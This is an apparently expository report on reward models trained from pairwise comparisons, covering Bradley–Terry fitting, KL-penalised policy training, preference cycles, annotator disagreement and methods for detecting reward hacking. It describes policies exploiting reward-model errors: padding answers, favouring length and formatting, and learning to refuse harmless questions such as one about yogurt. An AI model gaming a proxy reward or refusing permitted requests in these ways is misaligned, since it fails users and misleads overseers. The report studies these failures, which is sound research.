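# Reward models from pairwise comparisons: representing the feedback, improving the data, and detecting exploitation

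## How comparisons become a reward, and how the reward is exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. They start with a language model that already follows instructions and collect comparisons between its answers. They then fit a second network to these comparisons, called the reward model, which gives any prompt and response a single number. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high numbers. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of three kinds of training that now follow pre-training on text, alongside imitating example answers and reinforcement learning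 on problems with checkable solutions.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons because people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each one a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026). Training the policy, however, requires a number for each answer. Converting comparisons into numbers can lose information, and it produces a proxy reward, which is a score that stands in for what people want. Training maximises this score whether or not it matches what people want.

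### From a judgment to a score

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Response A recommends blotting the stain with cold water and a little mild detergent. Response B is longer, has tidier formatting, and recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool. An annotator marks A as better. The record holds the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how much better A is or why.

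To collect comparisons for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore put every pair from a prompt into the same training step.

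The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer. In place of the part that predicts the next word, developers attach a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. What remains is to say how two such numbers relate to an annotator's choice, and almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model for this. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with a parameter he called "playing strength", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history that Fang, Han and colleagues give in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model assumes that

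P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic formula in Bradley–Terry from an older model of consumer and transport choices. In that model, each option has a fixed reward, the person choosing perceives that reward plus a random error, and they pick the option with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the logistic formula follows exactly. On this reading, Bradley–Terry treats disagreement between annotators as random error around one shared set of scores.

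Fitting the scores is then a matter of making the recorded choices probable. For the carpet comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

If the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. Each training step corrects the gap between the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the scores gave to the annotator's choice. That strength is 0.27 if the annotator chose A, which the model already ranked higher, and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. Minimizing the average loss over all comparisons is maximum-likelihood estimation.

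The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to the carpet question leaves the gap between A and B at 1, the probability at 73%, and the loss unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt imply the same preference probabilities. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better. Practitioners pick a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

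*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a reward model's held-out accuracy as how often it scores the chosen response higher on comparisons not used in training, with ties counting as half. Benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025) apply the same kind of test to a fixed set of prompts for which the better answer is already settled, so that anyone can compare reward models.

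Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward model predicted the choices of labelers it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the annotator's mark reaches the policy only through the score. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

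average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response that the policy writes to prompt x, π_ref is the model from which training started, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes a response than the old one did, and averages it over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it learned, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

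This objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling for real text, because the sum runs over every possible response, but the formula shows how a score gap changes the odds. A gap of 1 in favour of A multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A one-point error in favour of the bleach would be amplified just as strongly. Actual training moves towards the exact optimum but stops well short of it. The arbitrary constant f(x) cancels here too, so the optimal policy doesn't depend on the zero point the developers chose.

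Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation, solves the same formula for the reward and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, uses n = 16. Selection also moves the distribution of outputs away from the starting model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only about 5 for 405. Researchers like best-of-n for experiments because they can optimize harder against a reward model just by drawing more samples.

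### Four ways for the score to be wrong

A reward model can misrank responses for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

One reason is the form of the model. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over a third response C 73% of the time. To match those rates, Bradley–Terry scores must place A one point above B and B one point above C. A is then two points above C, which implies that it wins 88% of those comparisons. If annotators choose A over C only 75% of the time, no three scores reproduce the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting finds the scores whose implied preference probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities are roughly 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 81% for A over C, all of which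 are wrong. More annotators would not help, because the model has too few free parameters. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities but only nine independent score gaps. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, are the extreme case of this mismatch.

Label noise means that some recorded preferences are wrong. Suppose every annotator prefers the detergent (A) to the bleach (B) but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. A then wins 90% of the recorded comparisons, and the best-fitting reward gap is 2.2. With clean data, the gap would grow without limit. Random slips like these shrink gaps but don't change the order if there are enough comparisons. Shared mistakes are worse because they can reverse the order. If most annotators don't know what bleach does to wool, B becomes the recorded winner and the gap changes sign. Noise is hard to distinguish from real differences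 in taste, and the 27% of cases in which two InstructGPT labelers disagreed presumably included both.

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from entirely correct labels. If careful answers tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by rewarding length. If the longer response wins in 70% of pairs, a scorer that only counts words will reach 70% accuracy, about what the InstructGPT reward model reached on unfamiliar labelers. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies preferred responses in the data without making them better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also lists an authoritative tone and heavy formatting as spurious features. A reward model that relied on such features would give the bleach answer a higher score because it is long and tidy.

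The last reason is poor coverage. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between responses from models that had only imitated example answers. During training, the policy drifts towards text that such models seldom write, so the reward model's scores for that text are extrapolations. *RewardBench 2*, for example, reports that a policy came out significantly worse when the reward model had learned from a different mixture of prompts than the policy was trained on, or when the two were trained from different base models. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's own responses, but this requires more work from annotators.

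### Errors and their exploitation

All four are properties of the reward model and exist before any policy trains against it. Wang and colleagues call this misspecification, meaning that the proxy reward does not preserve the ordering people want. Reward hacking follows when optimisation moves the policy towards responses that score well because of the error.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies exploited a harmlessness reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. When harmlessness carried most of the weight, the policies learned to refuse questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave those refusals high scores, while a second reward model that wasn't used in training gave them low ones. The scoring error mattered only because the policies learned to refuse. Two of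 the errors above probably combined to cause it. If refusals win on the dangerous prompts that fill a harmlessness dataset, refusal becomes a spurious feature, and the dataset has few harmless prompts to correct it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal answer to how bad an outcome must be to count as hacking. Under its strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable in this small setting. The paper proves that, over the set of all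 policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every learned reward is hackable by this standard, so the definition is more useful as a warning than as a test.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, but it allows a proxy to be very wrong on responses the base policy rarely produces, which is the coverage problem again. A policy that pads every answer but has also become slightly more accurate would not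 count as hacking if it still beats its base model on the true reward, even though the padding raised its proxy score without helping readers. This report includes such cases by using "reward hacking" to mean raising the proxy reward by means that do not improve the response, or that make it worse.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from loopholes in the training environment, such as a bug that lets a program skip its task, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. Exploitation of reward models fitted to comparisons mainly involves flawed signals, which call for different remedies than environment loopholes do.

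Held-out accuracy is a weak guide to how training will go, because the harm from a reward model's errors depends on which ones the policy reaches. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models with accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark and found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies. In the experiments of *RewardBench 2*, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, and only poor reward models produced noticeably worse ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests this is because accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally bad, although some are harmless to training and a few help it. In its experiments, weighting errors by their likely harm usually predicted training outcomes better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Best-of-n selection can directly show a gap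 between reward and quality. In the Bayesian reward-modelling experiments on small Gemma models, the plain Bradley–Terry model gave its selected responses the highest scores of the three reward models compared, but a separate evaluator rated those responses lowest.

The ten cases below address different points in this process. Three concern how feedback is represented: one predicts a spread of rewards where annotators disagree, one predicts the outcome of each pair without giving each response a single score, and one records how strongly annotators preferred an answer and why. Skywork-Reward-V2, which curated 40 million comparisons, concerns the data. The other six concern exploitation. The first is an experiment that measures how far optimisation can go before quality falls, and the second is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which the failure reached the public. The remaining four try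 to find or suppress exploitation through audits of surface features, adversarial search for comparisons that a reward model gets wrong, detectors that read a network's internal activations, and penalties added during policy training.

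## Annotators who disagree: predicting a distribution of rewards

Annotators often disagree for reasons that would still hold if they were asked again the next day. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the causes of disagreement in random samples of comparisons on which annotators had split, 100 from each of two datasets. Annotators differed over answer length and formatting, matters of taste, and when and how a model should refuse a request. The Bradley–Terry model treats all of these differences as random error.

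*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, and momentary slips. In the paper's example, a company asks its customers which answers they prefer from a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which harms low-income students much more than it helps the majority, who are only spared a little reading.

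The fitted score can favor the response with the lower mean utility. Suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B explains it. For 60% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. If everyone chooses the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, although the mean utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. More annotators would only make the 60% estimate more precise, because a comparison records which response someone prefers and not by how much. Graded ratings recover some of that magnitude, and ordinal reward models, which predict a probability for each grade, can use it. Policy training then enlarges the majority's lead. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the policy's odds of giving A instead of B by about 58, so the chatbot ends up far from a 60:40 mix.

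### Fitting one score is a form of voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so a response that wins more often needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs, and complete freedom to choose each response's score, and a real reward model meets none of these assumptions exactly. The theorem also holds with a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists.

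Borda count can disagree with the majority. In one of the paper's proofs, response C has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, D has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and E has utility 2 for everyone. The mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities prefer the same order on every pair: C beats D 60% of the time, C beats E 60% of the time, and D beats E 90% of the time. But because D beats E so often, it wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while C wins 60%. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks D first, with a reward about 0.15 higher than C's.

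Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If C's supporters made up just over 10% of annotators and falsely claimed to prefer E to D, D's average would drop below 60% and C would come first. Voting theorists have long known that voters can benefit from this kind of misreporting under Borda count.

If hidden context adds independent random deviations with the same distribution for every response, the fitted ranking still matches the order of mean utility under mild conditions. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because opinions vary far more about the response that explains the grant.

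No algorithm can recover mean utility from such comparisons in general. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. If B were instead worth 1 and −3 to the two halves, its mean would be −1. Annotators split 50:50 in both cases, so the data are identical even though B has the higher mean only in the first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that skipping the reward model doesn't help, because the policy from direct preference optimisation also follows Borda count.

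Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the aggregate. Mean utility requires measuring different people's gains on a common scale, and it gives a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. Borda count reduces the influence of extreme preferences, including those of the students who need the grant.

### When one score is enough

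Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition under which comparison data fit a Bradley–Terry model. For every prompt x and every compared pair y and y′, there must be a positive number h for each response such that

P(x, y beats y′) / P(x, y′ beats y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′),

where P is how often each outcome appears in the data. The reward is then log h. In practice this means that odds must multiply along a chain. The odds of C against D are 1.5 and those of D against E are 9, so C should beat E at odds of 13.5, or 93% of the time. It wins only 60%, and no set of scores can fit all three figures.

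The paper also connects the condition to how developers produce the data. Bradley–Terry holds if the winning and losing responses for a given prompt are drawn independently. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. A developer can make the draws independent by sampling good answers from one generator and bad answers from another. Editing a bad answer into a good one makes them dependent, and the paper treats strong violations of independence as a warning that Bradley–Terry may not fit. Preferences that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from independent draws, but a good fit doesn't show that they did.

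When the condition fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry model that minimizes the weighted KL divergence described earlier, because the loss equals that divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the scores. The weights can determine the ranking. With equal numbers of all three pairs, D came first, but without any comparisons between D and E, the best fit would put C ahead of both by 0.41. The choice of pairs therefore helps determine whose preferences prevail, even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

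Pukdee and colleagues trained on synthetic preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, and on an altered version that did not fit but had the same closest Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the data that fit and 6.6 on the data that did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining difference came from the Bradley–Terry form of the model.

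### Predicting a spread instead of a score

Distributional preference learning (DPL) still trains on comparisons, but it predicts a distribution of possible utilities for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution is supposed to indicate that hidden context matters for that response. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions of DPL.

The mean-and-variance version has two outputs for each response, a mean m and a standard deviation s, which define a normal distribution. It predicts

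P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, A wins only 64%. A small gap with little spread could also give 64%, so a single pair can't separate the two explanations. The evidence has to come from many pairs, because a response with a wide spread wins closer to half the time against weak and strong opponents alike.

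The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. It predicts the probability that A is preferred to B by adding up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's value is higher than B's, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a normal distribution, this version can represent a response that some people love and others hate. Training fits both versions by maximum likelihood, as with Bradley–Terry.

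Both formulas simplify by drawing the utilities of A and B independently, although in reality one person judges both. In the Pell Grant example, the true distributions would predict that A wins 48% of the time, when it actually wins 60%, so training would have to distort the distributions to match the data. The spread is therefore better read as a sign that annotators disagree than as a measurement of what they think. Predicting a spread also does not avoid the impossibility result for mean utility.

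The paper summarises a whole dataset with r², the variance of the means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. A value near 1 means that the responses explain nearly all the variation in utility, and a lower value suggests more hidden context. In synthetic data where a hidden coin flip affected only the responses in one range, the models predicted high variance in that range.

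### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their language-model test on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected. Annotators judged one part by which response was more helpful and the other by which was less harmful. Merging the two parts makes the criterion hidden context, but the models could still infer it from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Its labels matched the human ones 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The experiment thus tests a stronger conflict than the original dataset contains.

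They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, as the reward model. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on the combination. For the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the conflict between the two criteria showed up as a lower r² on the combined labels, even though the model wasn't given the criterion behind each label. The level of r² also depends on the version, so a value of 0.63 is hard to interpret without another value from the same kind of model.

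The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They collected 187 pairs of responses from ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with annotators on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

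| Training labels | Reward model | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | Standard | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Both | Categorical, scored by mean | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Both | Categorical, risk-averse | 66.2% | 13.4% |

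Risk-averse scoring replaces the mean with the 1% quantile, the value that the response's utility falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this is m − 2.33s. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while the safe refusal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful response has the higher mean, but risk-averse scoring ranks it lower because its 1% quantile is −1.7 and the refusal's is 0.8.

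The improvement came entirely from this change in scoring. Judged by their means, both DPL models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. With risk-averse scoring, the categorical model scored the harmful response higher in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance model improved by only about nine pairs. The researchers did not train a chatbot against any of these reward models to see whether it resisted jailbreaks.

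Penalising disagreement suits cases where one group's objection should be enough to reject a response, as with harmful content. It would make the Pell Grant case worse. Even a mean-and-variance model with the true means and standard deviations would score A at −0.5 and B at −7.4, because people disagree so much about B.

### Disagreement or lack of data

A wide spread could also mean that the reward model has seen too few similar responses. More data should reduce this model uncertainty but not genuine disagreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that DPL models only the disagreement, but a neural network's output for an unfamiliar response is still an extrapolation. The jailbreak results don't distinguish the two explanations, because responses to jailbreak prompts are probably both contested and unusual. The fall in r² is better evidence of disagreement. Each single-criterion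 model trained for about as many steps as the combined model but on fewer distinct comparisons, so a shortage of data would not explain why the combined model's r² was lowest.

Researchers usually measure model uncertainty by training several reward models and checking how far their scores differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten models on the same data and found that their scores for identical responses varied. The ten shared one frozen language model and differed only in their final layers, so comparing their scores would miss errors caused by the shared part. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty and annotator disagreement separately in a reinforcement-learning system, using the spread among several value networks for the first and the spread among repeated annotations for the second. *RewardUQ*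 (2026) compared common methods for estimating model uncertainty and found that the size and initialisation of the network mattered most for performance. A developer who gets a wide spread from one network should therefore check whether it also appears with another before attributing it to disagreement among annotators.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found a further weakness in the mean-and-variance approach. On four datasets, such models performed about as well as plain Bradley–Terry models. The predicted mean and variance stayed strongly correlated, so the variance added little independent information about disagreement. Adding two kinds of coarse extra labels, called anchors, made the two less correlated and improved both accuracy and calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Comparisons alone were apparently not enough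 to learn the variance well.

Comparing a predicted reward distribution with several people's ratings of the same response is the most direct check of whether its spread reflects disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) did this with two datasets and found that the predicted distributions more often had multiple peaks when human ratings were more divided. This supports reading the spread as disagreement, at least across groups of examples, but it doesn't show that disagreement caused any particular wide distribution.

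### What pairs cannot reveal about who disagrees

A distribution of rewards shows that people disagree, but a developer who wants to serve different groups also needs to know what each group likes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that binary comparisons cannot reveal this if each person contributes only one, however many people take part. If half the population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones equally strongly, every pair comes out 50:50, as if nobody cared about length. Bradley–Terry fits these data perfectly with equal scores, so a perfect fit doesn't rule out hidden context, such as which group each annotator belongs to.

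Asking people to choose among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of people assign a short, a medium and a long answer the values −2, 0 and 2, and the other half assign the reverse. If choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, 44% of people choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. An indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, without a full ranking. The theorem requires unlimited people, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, enough variation in those features, weights that are independent of the responses people see, and a distribution of weights without extremely heavy tails.

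Many binary comparisons from the same person can also identify that person's weights, but more features require more comparisons, and realistic reward models have very many features. Earlier work tried to use fewer comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and conditions the reward on it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting group preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that no other policy beats on all the objectives.

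A smaller goal is to find out whether a disagreement will last. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an anonymous 50:50 split could come from people choosing at random, from two stable camps, or from people who see a tie but have to choose anyway. A developer who removes one side's labels as noise would lose little if people chose at random, but would discard the preferences of half the population if there were two camps. Asking some annotators the same question twice distinguishes these two cases, because people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time and members of stable camps never do. Letting annotators abstain reveals the ties. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preferences, which would fail if annotators remembered their first answer. The supporting experiments used simulated data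 built to match the theory.

Tests of group-specific models also rely mostly on simulated people. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model, estimate from each person's choices which copy fits them best, retrain every copy with people weighted by those estimates, and repeat. They simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. The method was more accurate than a single shared model for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, but no difference exceeded three percentage points. The separate models still helped in building one policy for everyone. Measuring each group's loss relative to the best policy for that group, a procedure that gave more weight to the worst-served group reduced the largest loss from 3.18 with ordinary training to 1.73.

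Their test of three-way choices used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per simulated user. Replacing binary choices with three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposite pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on larger datasets with the personalities known reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposite pair, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap.

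## The General Preference Model: representing cyclic preferences

An annotator can follow a sensible rule and still produce preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose the annotator picks the shorter of two answers unless it contains at least two more factual errors than the other. Answer A has 200 words and two errors, B has 300 words and one error, and C has 400 words and none. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C, because the shorter answer has only one extra error in each pair, but prefers C to A, because A has two more errors. These preferences form a cycle, so the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

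Cycles also arise when people with consistent rankings vote together. If one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The same can happen when the votes come from different criteria instead of different people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such a cycle among GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the open model Qwen1.5-14B by counting three performance measures as votes on each pair. The measures came from a list that included accuracy, running time and output length.

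Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes three grades of consistency. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. Bradley–Terry scores always satisfy the strong version. The earlier utility example, in which C beat D 60% of the time, D beat E 90% and C beat E 60%, satisfies the moderate version but not the strong one. A cycle fails even the weak version, so no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair.

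Okahara and colleagues also separate the cyclic part of a set of preferences from the part that scores can explain. They add up the log-odds of each pair around the triangle. Differences between scores cancel, so anything left over is cyclic. In the first section's example, A beat B 73% of the time, B beat C 73% and A beat C 75%. The log-odds from A to B, B to C and back to A are 1, 1 and −1.1, which sum to 0.9, or 0.3 per pair. These preferences therefore have a substantial cyclic part even though A clearly ranks first and C last.

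### How often judges produce cycles

Many preference datasets cannot reveal a cycle because they contain only one comparison per prompt. Rankings, such as those OpenAI's labelers gave for InstructGPT, cannot reveal one either, because they necessarily put all responses in one order. Okahara and colleagues cite studies from 1969 and 2018 in which people made inconsistent judgments, but both predate the comparison of chatbot answers. The measured rates of cycles in chatbot comparisons come mainly from AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better answer.

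In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges compared answers from three models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were about equally good. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. On long-form question answering, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

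Some of these cycles are probably noise. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that rate, and Xu and colleagues suspect it could not tell the answers apart. They also trace part of the problem to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, with each pair shown in both orders, they found no cycle among 20 models.

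Researchers disagree about what to do with cycles. The curation method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead explains a language model's cyclic choices as a mixture of several coherent orderings. Repeating the comparisons would help distinguish noise from real preferences, since a cycle that arose by chance would usually disappear or change direction.

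### A vector for each response

A general preference model predicts which of two responses will be preferred without first scoring each one. The obvious design is to feed both responses to one network and train it to predict the winner. This can represent cyclic preferences, but the prediction may change when the responses are swapped, and the network has to run once for every pair. Comparing sixteen responses with one another takes 120 runs, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders.

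*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM). Like a Bradley–Terry reward model, the GPM reads each response separately, but it produces a vector instead of a single number. Sixteen responses therefore need only 16 runs of the network, plus a little arithmetic to compare the vectors.

In the simplest version, response A has a vector (a₁, a₂) and response B has a vector (b₁, b₂). The model predicts

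s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ and P(A beats B) = σ(s(A, B)).

The score s is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes only its sign, so the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A add up to one. The score equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. If every vector has the form (r, 1), s is the difference between the two values of r, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

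A cycle needs vectors that spread around the whole circle. If A, B and C have length 1 and lie at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, each is 120° from the next, so all three scores are sin 120° = 0.87. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 0.70. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 0.50 for every pair, because each response wins 70% of its comparisons against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three get the same score.

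Two numbers per response are still too few for many realistic patterns. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats all three members of the cycle. In two dimensions, D can beat only responses whose vectors lie less than 180° anticlockwise from its own, and the three vectors of a cycle never fit into half a circle.

Zhang and colleagues give each response several pairs of numbers, called blocks, and add up the scores:

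s(A, B) = Σ λₗ(x) · (score of A against B in block l).

The weight λₗ(x) depends only on the prompt x, so different qualities can matter for different requests. The weights also allow more confident predictions. Because the network scales each complete vector to length 1, no probability could exceed 73% if all weights were 1. Raising the weight to 5 in the example above would make each response beat the next 99% of the time. With suitable vectors, K/2 blocks can represent any set of log-odds among an even number K of responses. Three blocks are therefore enough for six responses, but not for every pattern among 16.

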